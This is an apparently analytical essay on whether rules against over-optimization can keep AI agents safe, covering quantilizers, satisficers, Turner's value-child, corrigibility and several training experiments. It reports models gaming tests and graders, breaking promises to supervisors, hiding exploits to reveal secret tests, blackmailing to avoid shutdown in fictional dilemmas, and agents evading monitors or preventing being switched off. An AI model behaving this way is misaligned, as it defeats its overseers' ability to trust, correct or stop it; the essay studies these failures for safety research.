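Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, finds that designers who try to handle moral uncertainty face the same regress as the philosophers, and argues that the existing proposals for where to stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about agents that repair their own mistakes. Such an agent has to check how well it is doing, but the check can fail, and so can a check on the check. The regress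 might stop at feedback from the environment or at a tolerance for imperfect repairs, but each stopping point has a drawback. With over-optimization, the feedback from the environment may be the catastrophe itself.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Demski's proposal, wanted to stop the hierarchy much earlier. He doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels, because the questions quickly become hard to think about. At the lowest level, people judge plans. At the next, they judge whether a value function can be trusted on every plan in a collection, and above that, whether a method for choosing such collections can be trusted. In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah asked what the point was of supporting levels that nobody gives feedback on, and whether Demski would be content with five levels if people turned out to be unable to judge anything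 from level 6 upwards.

Demski agreed that people would need to supply a lot of information about many levels, but wanted a system that could accept feedback at any level without needing it at every level. Demski compared this to Bayes' law, which is valuable because it covers any evidence, although we only ever see a narrow range. A candidate has to be a compact program that can answer questions about all the levels, so it will tend to use the same machinery for each, and a correction at one level should affect the others. A correction at level 3 is also an example of good judgement at level 4. If people fail at level 6 only because they can't keep so many levels in mind, the system should work out what they would say with a better memory. Demski thought the same problems keep appearing at each level, so a theory of all the levels might solve them once instead of pushing them up another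 level.

This reply assumes that the system generalizes as people would want, which is hard to check at the levels people can't judge.

Shah also thought the system could get stuck with its first interpretation. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can teach the system to misread everything that follows. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback. Demski answered that the designers could restart training whenever new feedback arrives. The first round would take all the feedback literally, and later rounds would reinterpret all of it, so the system could improve without favouring whatever came first. This would take far too many resources in practice, and Demski offered it only to show that the dilemma can be avoided. Shah still suspected that the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and they left the point unresolved. Demski's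 answer deals with the order of the feedback, but not with a first value function that misreads all of it.

Shah instead proposes giving up on a method that works at any level of ability, and using one that is good enough for the next generation of systems and fails in ways people can notice and repair. For example, an agent could follow a safe baseline policy except in situations on an approved list. A classifier, thoroughly tested by people, would decide whether the current situation is on the list. If the list is too short, the agent can't do some of its tasks, so people can see the problem and extend the list over time.

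The classifier is one more proxy, and an agent that maximizes V would have a reason to look for situations that the classifier wrongly approves. But people can test a yes-or-no classifier more easily than they can judge a hierarchy of value functions. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, as a heavy impact penalty does, but people can loosen this restriction one situation at a time.

Demski mainly worried that people might misjudge how capable a system is. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could imitate many different kinds of people, so it had abilities that no single imitation revealed. If a system is smarter than it appears, tests designed for a weaker one may miss what it can do. Shah expected designers to catch most of this by inspecting the system's reasoning, trying it in hypothetical situations and using earlier systems to help examine later ones. Both agreed that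 no fixed way of interpreting feedback would hold up for an arbitrarily capable system. Shah proposed building systems well beyond human ability with methods that still worked at that level, then using those systems to help design the next generation.

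## Does the problem arise if the agent does not search against the rule?

Every level of Demski's hierarchy has to withstand a search, because each round selects whatever scores near the top. Alex Turner, who designed attainable utility preservation, argued in a series of 2022 essays that the search itself is the mistake. In Turner's view, designers who need a flawless formula have already chosen the wrong kind of agent, and a different kind could be safe even if its motives were quite flawed.

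### Two children

Turner gives the example of a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. Suppose she could change what he cares about. She might make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the boy value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

At first evaluation-child and value-child act alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realizing it, gives slightly better marks to any plan that puts her son near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that looking at some strange scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a mark of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He would have every reason to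 do it, because he wants high marks. Value-child could discover the same trick, but it wouldn't appeal to him because it involves no hard work.

The mother's judgement stands for any formula, and evaluation-child stands for any agent that searches all possible plans for the one the formula rates highest. Turner thinks simpler goals don't help, because a superintelligent agent would defeat a formula for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry as surely as one for human values. He puts the chance that anyone will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent agent at about 5%.

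Turner pictures values, including value-child's, as bundles of small influences on decisions, each active only in some situations. In a person who likes candy, one influence might prompt them to grab any candy they see, another might prompt them to look for some when they are hungry, and a third might make their mouth water when they hear the word. Without the third, the person would still like candy. None of these influences scores every possible future, so a search has no such score to push to an extreme.

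Some of the influences can even be bad. Turner imagines a kind husband who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this, he will stay away from the house.

An agent that does not search against the rule can still plan. Turner sketches a diamond-making agent that starts with the plan of doing nothing, thinks of five changes, adopts the first that it expects to yield more diamonds, and repeats this until no change helps. It also predicts where its own thinking will lead, so it doesn't start imagining in detail a superintelligence that wants to trick it, since that would be a poor way to get diamonds.

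All three premises of the general objection can be true of this agent, and its rule may well have loopholes that score highly. But the objection's conclusion also assumes that the agent searches for the highest score the rule's wording allows, and Turner denies this. A rule against over-optimization would be one more influence on the agent's decisions. An agent that disliked drastic action, in its own rough sense of "drastic", would not look for drastic plans outside that definition, unlike Armstrong's agent, which does so when it builds a helper robot.

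### Where the plans come from

The diamond-making agent's safety does not come from considering only five changes at a time. Over two hundred rounds, it considers up to 1,000 plans. If these were drawn at random from the earlier list of a million, there would be about a one in ten chance that they included an extreme plan the rule had missed, and the agent would probably adopt it. Rohin Shah told Turner something similar, that choosing among two or three plans is no safer in itself because some process produced those plans.

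Turner answers that the agent's motives also shape which plans occur to it. An agent that wants high marks gets better at thinking of ways to fool the marker, while one that wants diamonds gets better at thinking of ways to make them.

Shah's larger objection was that somebody has to instil the motives, and this can go wrong just as writing a formula can. The mother might produce a son who values challenges that require hard work, and who takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A trainer might accidentally reward the diamond-making agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with quartz. Such an agent never looks for errors in its motives, because the mistaken motives drive its search.

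Turner replied that values don't have to be exact, and gave the example of an influence that controls a person's decisions only when they see a certain QR code, which would probably make no difference to their life. Shah agreed that deleting a piece of a value does little harm, but the danger is a piece that points at the wrong thing.

Turner's argument seems right about incomplete motives but much weaker about misdirected ones. If the agent's idea of "drastic" leaves out work done by other machines, it will build the helper whenever that is the convenient way to do the job. The design does remove the search pressure that makes rare exceptions likely to be chosen. How much protection this gives depends on how often a convenient plan happens to be a drastic one that the agent's idea of "drastic" leaves out.

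### When maximizing must do harm

Turner relies on thought experiments. Sven Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, looks for exact conditions under which maximizing a proxy is harmful. It starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy covers only some of the features that people care about.

Neth argues that their condition for harm is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, so that U = x + y. Resources limit them to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, neither feature can fall below zero, and the proxy is x alone. The condition holds, and maximizing the proxy leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0. People who started with 3 of each fall from a utility of 6 to about 4.25, but people who started with 2 of each rise from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is therefore too weak to guarantee a loss. It is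 too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a lowest possible value, although proxies can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's Actual Balance condition holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, a process that converges on the proxy's maximum ends up below where it started. This explains the earlier x + 2y table, where the condition holds with a pool of 20, because the best state without any y is worth less than the starting point, and fails with a pool of 40, because that state is worth more. To apply the condition, people only need to rank states, not say how much better one is than another.

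Neth doesn't discuss rules about optimizing separately, but the theorem bears on impact penalties because an agent under such a penalty still maximizes a score, V − μR. If the agent can always raise that score by taking resources from something that both V and R omit, it will reduce that thing to its minimum. The theorem doesn't cover quantilizers or value-child, since neither maximizes anything, and Neth sets aside the dispute over whether AI systems are maximizers.

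Neth considers one rule about how hard to optimize, called "chill optimization". People let the system maximize its proxy until things start getting worse, then stop it, look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether U is rising or falling. With a pool of 20 in the x + 2y example, they would stop just past x = 10, with U close to 30. If they noticed five units late, U would be 25, still above the starting 22. With a pool of 12, where the damage begins at once, the same delay would leave U at 17.

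Neth concedes that harm may take time to appear, that something else may be causing it, and that the system may not let people switch it off. An agent that expected people to stop it could raise V further by keeping them from noticing the decline.

### Content with good enough

An agent could instead stop optimizing on its own once it finds a plan that is good enough. A satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips accepts a 90% chance of making ten, and has no need to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

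Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that this is less safe than it looks. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U if the agent satisfices U]

A satisficer that turns itself into a maximizer will get at least as close to its required level, whatever that level is, as it would by remaining a satisficer. If the task is complicated and the satisficer can easily change its own program, this may be the simplest way to complete the task.

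A commenter illustrated the argument with Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximizer would refuse them, for an expected total of 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss. Another commenter noted that she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but she would then be acting like a maximizer.

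Much depends on whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips, as Sally's does, or to the actual number. With a limit on the actual number, a tenth paperclip would be worth nothing to her, so both strategies would be worth 8.5 and she would have no reason to change. She would also refuse a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which a satisficer of Armstrong's kind would accept. But this version of Sally already maximizes a score with a ceiling, and like the agent in the flooded workplace, she might take extreme measures to be more certain of reaching it.

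The satisficer doesn't have to change itself. It could build a separate maximizer, which might carry on after the satisficer had met its target, or a self-copying paperclip machine that maximizes nothing and is still very dangerous. All of these plans meet the target, so what the satisficer does depends on how it breaks ties. Nothing in the design rules out building a maximizer, but this is a weaker claim than the one in Armstrong's title. Armstrong also considered requiring the expected score to stay above the target from then on. The agent could comply by blinding itself once it reached the target, because its expectations can't fall if it learns nothing new.

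One repair is to set an upper limit as well as a lower one. A commenter suggested an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, so that becoming an unrestricted maximizer would overshoot. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a similar idea for several measures at once. Its agent plans so that the expected totals fall within a target set, never combines the measures into a single value, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that qualify. The target set doesn't exclude a drastic method whose totals fall within it, so the safety criteria have to exclude it. If the agent picks whichever policy does best on those criteria, it is searching against them.

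An agent with good motives also has to keep them. Turner expects value-child to notice how his values might drift and to prevent it, because drift would lead to less hard work. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that inaccurate knowledge does not lead to such drift, but imperfect optimization can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. For example, if each rewrite preserved 99% of what mattered, 37% would be left after 100 rewrites. The result concerns agents that pursue a utility function imperfectly, so it applies more directly to satisficers, which settle for good enough by design, than to value-child.

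Agents that can plan may also drift towards maximizing. A commenter asked Turner about a person who keeps improving how they judge plans and considers more and more of them. At some point, it seems odd to deny that this person is optimizing for their own judgements. Turner answered that it depends on whether a high rating is the aim of the planning or a side effect, which is hard to see from outside.

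### Training is also a search

Even if an agent does not try to maximize a score, training still runs a search, because it scores many attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever did well. Suppose a model games its tests, and its developers add a reward model and a monitor that reads its reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that the combination is just a new reward with errors of its own. The reward model may generalize wrongly, the monitor may miss disguised reasoning, and training pushes the model towards whatever the combination scores highest. The behaviour the developers want is still only metastable, meaning that enough pressure can dislodge it. The regress therefore returns even if the model does not want a high score.

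Turner accepts scoring behaviour in training but objects to producing an agent that aims at the score. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent may not care about reward at all. Similarly, evolution selected human genes for reproduction, but people don't try to have as many children as possible.

Evaluation-child and value-child behave alike as long as the mother judges accurately, so she would reward both equally. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns as much reward as one that wants what its developers intend, so training can't distinguish between them.

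### Tests on trained models

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. When the instructions encouraged this, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model on them, paired with instructions that no longer encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before training.

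The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of this reasoning referred to the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. Other models cheated more after training on the same data than after training with the original instructions, although GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less than before training.

Turner, who supervised the project, took this as support for the view that reward reinforces computations. Commenters noted that the reasoning was part of the training text, so the experiment shows only that training reinforces written reasoning and leaves open whether it also reinforces the hidden computations behind an answer. The result should also worry anyone hoping to train a value-child, because rewarding only the right behaviour made the model worse.

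Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether training makes a model serve its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy does what it learned the grader prefers, the model is serving the grader. The researchers used documents because a capable model that was told its grader's preference outright might recognize the test and choose whatever it thought the evaluator wanted to see.

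They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. As training went on, the model sided with the grader more on choices of programming style, averaged over 14 evaluations, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

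| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one feature of programming style, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison, the shift for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points.

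The late o3 model looks a lot like evaluation-child, though nobody set out to build one. The main evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main programming evaluations. The test also measures whether a model does what it thinks the grader wants, not whether it searches for the grader's mistakes. Separate evidence of such searching comes from an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which Højmark and colleagues cite. In that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

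An experiment that varied the amount of search would separate the positions better. Researchers could train one agent to choose plans by an explicit score and another to act on learned motives, then give both more time to plan. Bakshi and Bose's robots supply part of the comparison, because they often did worse when they searched hard with a learned scorer than when they did not search. On Turner's argument, an agent with learned motives would hold up better as its planning improved, while on Shah's it would go wrong wherever those motives were directed at the wrong thing. Researchers could also repeat the document test on models trained in different ways. If some kind of training made a model more capable without making it more responsive to the grader, designers would have a reason to think they could produce value-child on purpose.

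## Are rules about optimizing easier to get right than values?

Shah objected to Turner that whoever builds an agent has to give it a goal, and may give it the wrong one. Designers can therefore put most of their effort into specifying what people value, or they can settle for a rough proxy and focus on specifying how cautiously the agent should pursue it. Every rule against over-optimization rests on the hope that the second task is easier.

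### Length

The quantilizer's rule fits in one sentence: rank the actions a trusted person might take by their proxy score, and pick one at random from the top 1%. The same rule applies to a nail factory and a content recommender. Nobody has managed to write down human values at any length, and in the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah is pessimistic about trying because they are so complex that even people would get them wrong. My example from Marklund and colleagues' theorem needed about 4 million bits of information about the true objective, while choosing q from a hundred possible settings takes fewer than seven bits.

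But those seven bits leave out the reference distribution, which contains most of the content. A program can't apply words such as "extreme", "normal" and "similar" until someone supplies a measure. Suppose an agent delivers letters in an office. On Monday it finds a better route and delivers three times as many as usual. On Tuesday it delivers the usual number and opens one. If the measure counts letters moved, Monday was extreme and Tuesday was normal. Most people would say the opposite, because they care about privacy and don't much mind how many letters move. The designer can add a heavy weight for opened envelopes, but that puts a human value into the rule, and an agent in a hospital will need different weights.

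A reference distribution does better here. Trusted clerks hardly ever open other people's letters, so opening one counts as abnormal even if nobody explains why. The designer still has to decide whom to trust and in what circumstances, since pumping fifty tonnes of water out of a building is normal in a flood but bizarre on a dry day. But these choices require less than a full list of values, because we can recognize a careful clerk without being able to say everything that makes them careful.

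The idea of going too far also feels simpler than it is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this point about irrationality, which is also easier to recognize than to define. In one experiment it cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their irrationality would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Judgements of what is rational also differ between and within cultures, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. Judgements of what is excessive probably vary about as much.

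### Short rules in tax law

Tax authorities have been dealing with the nearest unblocked strategy for about a century. A legislature taxes one arrangement, advisers devise a similar one that the text does not cover, and the legislature closes that one too. Several countries have added a general rule about how people pursue tax savings, without changing the definition of income. This kind of rule is a close human counterpart to a rule against over-optimization.

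In 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against Evelyn Gregory, who had created a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it six days later to reduce the tax on them. The steps followed the wording of the statute on corporate reorganizations, but the Court disallowed the saving because the company had no business purpose. Courts built a doctrine on such cases, and in 2010 Congress wrote it into the tax code as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, federal income tax effects are set aside, and the transaction must still meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer must still have a substantial purpose for it. Expected profit helps only if it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit, so a profit of $1 million would probably not be enough for a deal that saves $50 million in tax. Taxpayers who don't meet both requirements owe a penalty of 20%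 of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the transaction, and they can't plead good faith.

Congress gave no number for "substantial" and left the courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant. The courts have disagreed. In a 2023 case about the company Liberty Global, a federal court in Colorado held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a transaction fails the two tests. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court treated relevance as a separate question.

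The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, covers abusive arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", considering factors such as the policy behind the tax provisions and whether the steps are contrived. An independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority, HMRC, applies the rule. Tribunals and courts make the final decision, but they must take into account the panel's opinion and the official guidance the panel has approved.

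Not much is known about how well either rule works. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation forecast that the US provision would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, but a forecast doesn't show how much it actually raised. The UK panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme that rewarded company directors with gold, and its opinions have mostly gone against the taxpayer. But Parliament introduced other measures in the same years, including a 2014 power to make users of disputed schemes pay the tax up front, so it is hard to say how much any one of them achieved. The schemes that a rule deters are also hard to count, because they leave no record.

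Both rules can be short because judges decide how they apply. If Congress had written "at least 10%" instead of "substantial", an adviser with a $50 million saving to protect would have built in a $5 million profit. A judge looks at the scheme somebody built and can reject it for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand. A taxpayer also gets few attempts, each slow and expensive, while an agent can test a million plans against a formula in private, and the formula will give the same answer every time. Designers could have a person act as the judge, but people are slow. They could use a trained model instead, but an agent that can consult the model as often as it likes can search for its mistakes.

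### Learning the rule by watching people

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the measure is too hard to write down, an agent can't learn it just by observing how far careful people push their own goals. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

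Suppose someone drinks tea every morning and never coffee. They may prefer tea and choose sensibly, prefer coffee and always pick what they like least, or have no preference and act from habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour for ever, so watching for longer can't show which is right. For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into the behaviour observed. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that if the worst possible mistake loses 100 points, then whatever the agent does loses at least 50 under some reward function that fits the evidence.

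When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That does not help here either, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. The coffee account is the tea account with two minus signs added, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The account with no preferences is among the simplest of all, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. The account that we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include every bias and its size. (This last step is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a programming language in which something like flipping a sign takes little code.)

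A rule about how hard to pursue a goal is part of the planner, so the theorem applies to it directly. For example, a factory owner who makes 1,000 nails a day and then stops may be wary of pushing production too far, may have orders for only 1,000, or may be tired. The owner's behaviour is the same in all three cases, but an agent with a hundred times the owner's capacity should stay near 1,000 in the first two and make many more in the third.

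People infer each other's motives and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation. A common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often. Demski objects that a learner with this assumption must treat the most common choice as the best one. If 80% of people fall for the trap in a puzzle, the learner will calculate that they prefer the wrong answer, by about 1.4 points in the usual formula (the natural logarithm of 80/20). Shah replies that training with a crude assumption can still produce an agent with a better one. A language model trained on human comparisons might learn to interpret instructions sensibly, even though the training formula treats people as noisily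 rational.

The theorem doesn't apply to one kind of rule. Building a quantilizer requires knowing what trusted people do, which can be observed, but not why they do it. This is an advantage of limiting an agent over teaching it values, though the agent inherits people's ordinary mistakes along with any errors in the imitation.

Other rules need the missing assumptions. People could supply some of them by direct instruction, but instruction about optimizing is scarce. An inspector can check thousands of nails in a day, but cases where someone pushed a goal too far come up less often, may be recognizable only after the damage, and leave people arguing about what went wrong. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski describes feedback about norms as varied but sparse, and doubts that people can judge an agent's reasoning without powerful tools for inspecting a model's internals.

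### Tolerance of error

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) offers the most hopeful argument that a rule need not be exact. It calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An agent with a slightly distorted copy of people's values will tend to build successors with the same distortion, whereas a corrigible agent would prefer successors that share people's actual preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that people would like its understanding to improve. Corrigibility may therefore have a basin of attraction, a region of starting points that all lead to it. If it does, a formalization only needs to be accurate enough to start an agent inside that region.

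A small model shows what the argument requires. Suppose an agent's error is its distance from what people want, and each new generation adds 1 unit to it. One agent copies its values to its successor. The other starts with four times the error, but each generation also removes half of the error it inherits.

| Generation | Agent that copies its values | Agent that corrects itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
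| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.0 |

The second agent's final error depends mostly on the target it corrects towards and hardly at all on its starting error. Suppose it corrects towards people's answers to its questions, and its own influence has moved those answers 30 units from what people want. It then ends up about 30 units off, further than it began.

Christiano gives reasons to think that the target is easy to hit. An agent does not need a precise model of people to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press its off button, or that they dislike being misled. He expects it to be easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent such a plan, so a smarter agent should get this right more often. Yudkowsky objected that the judgement only looks easy to humans. Christiano also excludes agents that defer to people merely as a means to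 values they think they share with them, because even a slight disagreement about those values would make the agent and the people opponents.

Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility has a simple core, but that designers should not rely on it until they can formalize it and check it themselves. An AI might behave well while it is weaker than people, then reconsider the same principle with more intelligence and reach an extreme conclusion. Christiano expects the principle to shape how the agent reasons, rather than be a premise it could reconsider. This is close to Turner's picture of value-child, and it relies on training to instil that way of reasoning. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures in the learning itself, and he thinks there is perhaps a 50–50 chance that a clean concept exists that could be stated in advance.

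Demski and Shah disagree about how exact the concept of corrigibility has to be. Demski says a corrigible agent is cautious about whether it is corrigible, as well as about whether its values are right. This suggests to Demski that no definition at a fixed level will capture corrigibility, since the idea is roughly to distrust any value function specified at any fixed level. Demski also expects most approximate notions of "being helpful" to permit manipulation. Small errors could matter even in an agent only slightly smarter than any person, because society rewards the best performers disproportionately. The best-selling author, for example, has far more influence than the tenth.

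Shah thinks that any safety plan has to get some concept right, in the sense that the concept must still hold when something like COVID arrives. But it can be more conservative than the designers would like. An agent that checks in with people too often is less useful, but it can later hand over to a successor that checks in less. Shah also aims to avoid building an agent that works against its safeguards in the first place, whereas Demski wants safeguards that would hold even if we built one by mistake. Demski objects to "it's probably fine" arguments because the risks add up. If ten independent steps are each 95% likely to be fine, there is only a 60% chance that all of them are.

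Rules about optimizing have their clearest advantage over values in Shah's second sense, because designers know which direction is safe. If they aren't sure whether q should be 1% or 10%, they can start at 10% and tighten the selection later. If an impact penalty is too heavy, the agent does nothing and people notice. Designers who aren't sure whether people want nails or metal rods have no similarly cautious choice. Starting strict isn't always safe, though, because doing nothing is dangerous when an agent is already driving a car.

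It also corrects only errors in how strict a rule is. In the helper-robot example, no weight on the penalty made the agent do the job itself, because the penalty measured the wrong thing. The letter-opening agent has the same problem, and a tighter limit on the number of letters moved would not protect anyone's privacy. So rules tolerate a wrong setting much better than values do, but a rule that measures the wrong thing is about as dangerous as a wrong value.

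### Testability

Experiments on language models give some evidence about which lessons carry over to untested situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on several kinds of extra data. They measured how often it misbehaved across three tests using fictional dilemmas, in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

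| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model takes no action, so they look least like the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, and the model trained on them also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit. Training on the test-like data improved test results without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues note that this kind of training is risky because it hides a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet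 4.5 on similar dilemmas, and it had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice data mattered as well as its topic. In a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In a comparison that started from a less trained model, these together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning did not undo the gains.

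A result in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) matches Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Models first read documents about a written specification of how to behave, then went through the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. The examples alone did not determine the values, just as the tea drinker's habits do not determine their preferences, and the documents supplied the missing assumptions. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec took a similar direction, removing much of the detailed style guidance on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

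These results favour general principles over lists of cases, which is part of the argument for rules about optimizing. They don't show that restraint is easier to teach than values, because the advice conversations taught both at once. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards when training encourages it, which is the failure a rule against over-optimization is meant to prevent. A fairer test would teach one model the reasons for not pushing goals too far and another the reasons behind particular values, then give both a faulty proxy and plenty of time to search.

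Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older and smaller models, and a method can generalize to one set of audits without generalizing everywhere. But Lindsey's account gives reason to doubt that any principle will generalize reliably from its training examples to every task, as a general rule must.

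Lindsey also reports that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. People therefore learn less about a model's restraint from reading its reasoning than they used to. They can still judge the finished work, where mistakes about values usually appear.

Specific failures are easier to test and repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those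 that 28 experienced human researchers produced in up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, and they contrast them with problems where people's judgement may miss the errors.

A failure of restraint is closer to the second kind. As the example of a million plans showed, a rule can pass every test with a weak search and fail with a stronger one, so a convincing test needs a search at least as strong as the one the agent will use in practice. Testing whether a model flatters people has less of this difficulty. Values are therefore easier to test than rules about optimizing, at least the many values that people can turn into separate benchmarks.

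### Cost of failure

An error in the general rule can affect every task at once, while an error in one proxy spoils only one task. Suppose an agent does 1,000 different jobs, and 1% of the proxies contain a fault that a hard search would turn into a disaster. Without a rule, about ten jobs end in disaster. With a rule that has a 1% chance of being worthless and otherwise works perfectly, there is a 99% chance that no jobs end in disaster and a 1% chance that about ten do.

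So far the rule only helps. But designers who trust it will probably let the agent search harder, because the rule is supposed to make that safe. If they let it search so hard that every proxy would fail without the rule, the benefit disappears.

| Situation | Average number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | almost 100% |
| Rule, with the search as before | 0.1 | 1% |
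| Rule, with a search hard enough to break every proxy | 10 | 1% |

The average in the last row is the same as with no rule, but all 1,000 disasters happen together. The designers would also have had no warning, because a faulty general rule may look perfect until it is needed. Faulty proxies cause trouble early and separately, so people can learn from the first few.

Relying on a single rule also makes repairs easier. Someone who finds a fault in the rule can fix it once for all 1,000 jobs, whereas fixing ten faulty proxies takes ten repairs and leaves the other jobs no safer. Whether this outweighs the danger depends on whether people survive the first failure. They can improve their chances by introducing the rule in a few jobs first and increasing the search more slowly than the rule alone would seem to allow.
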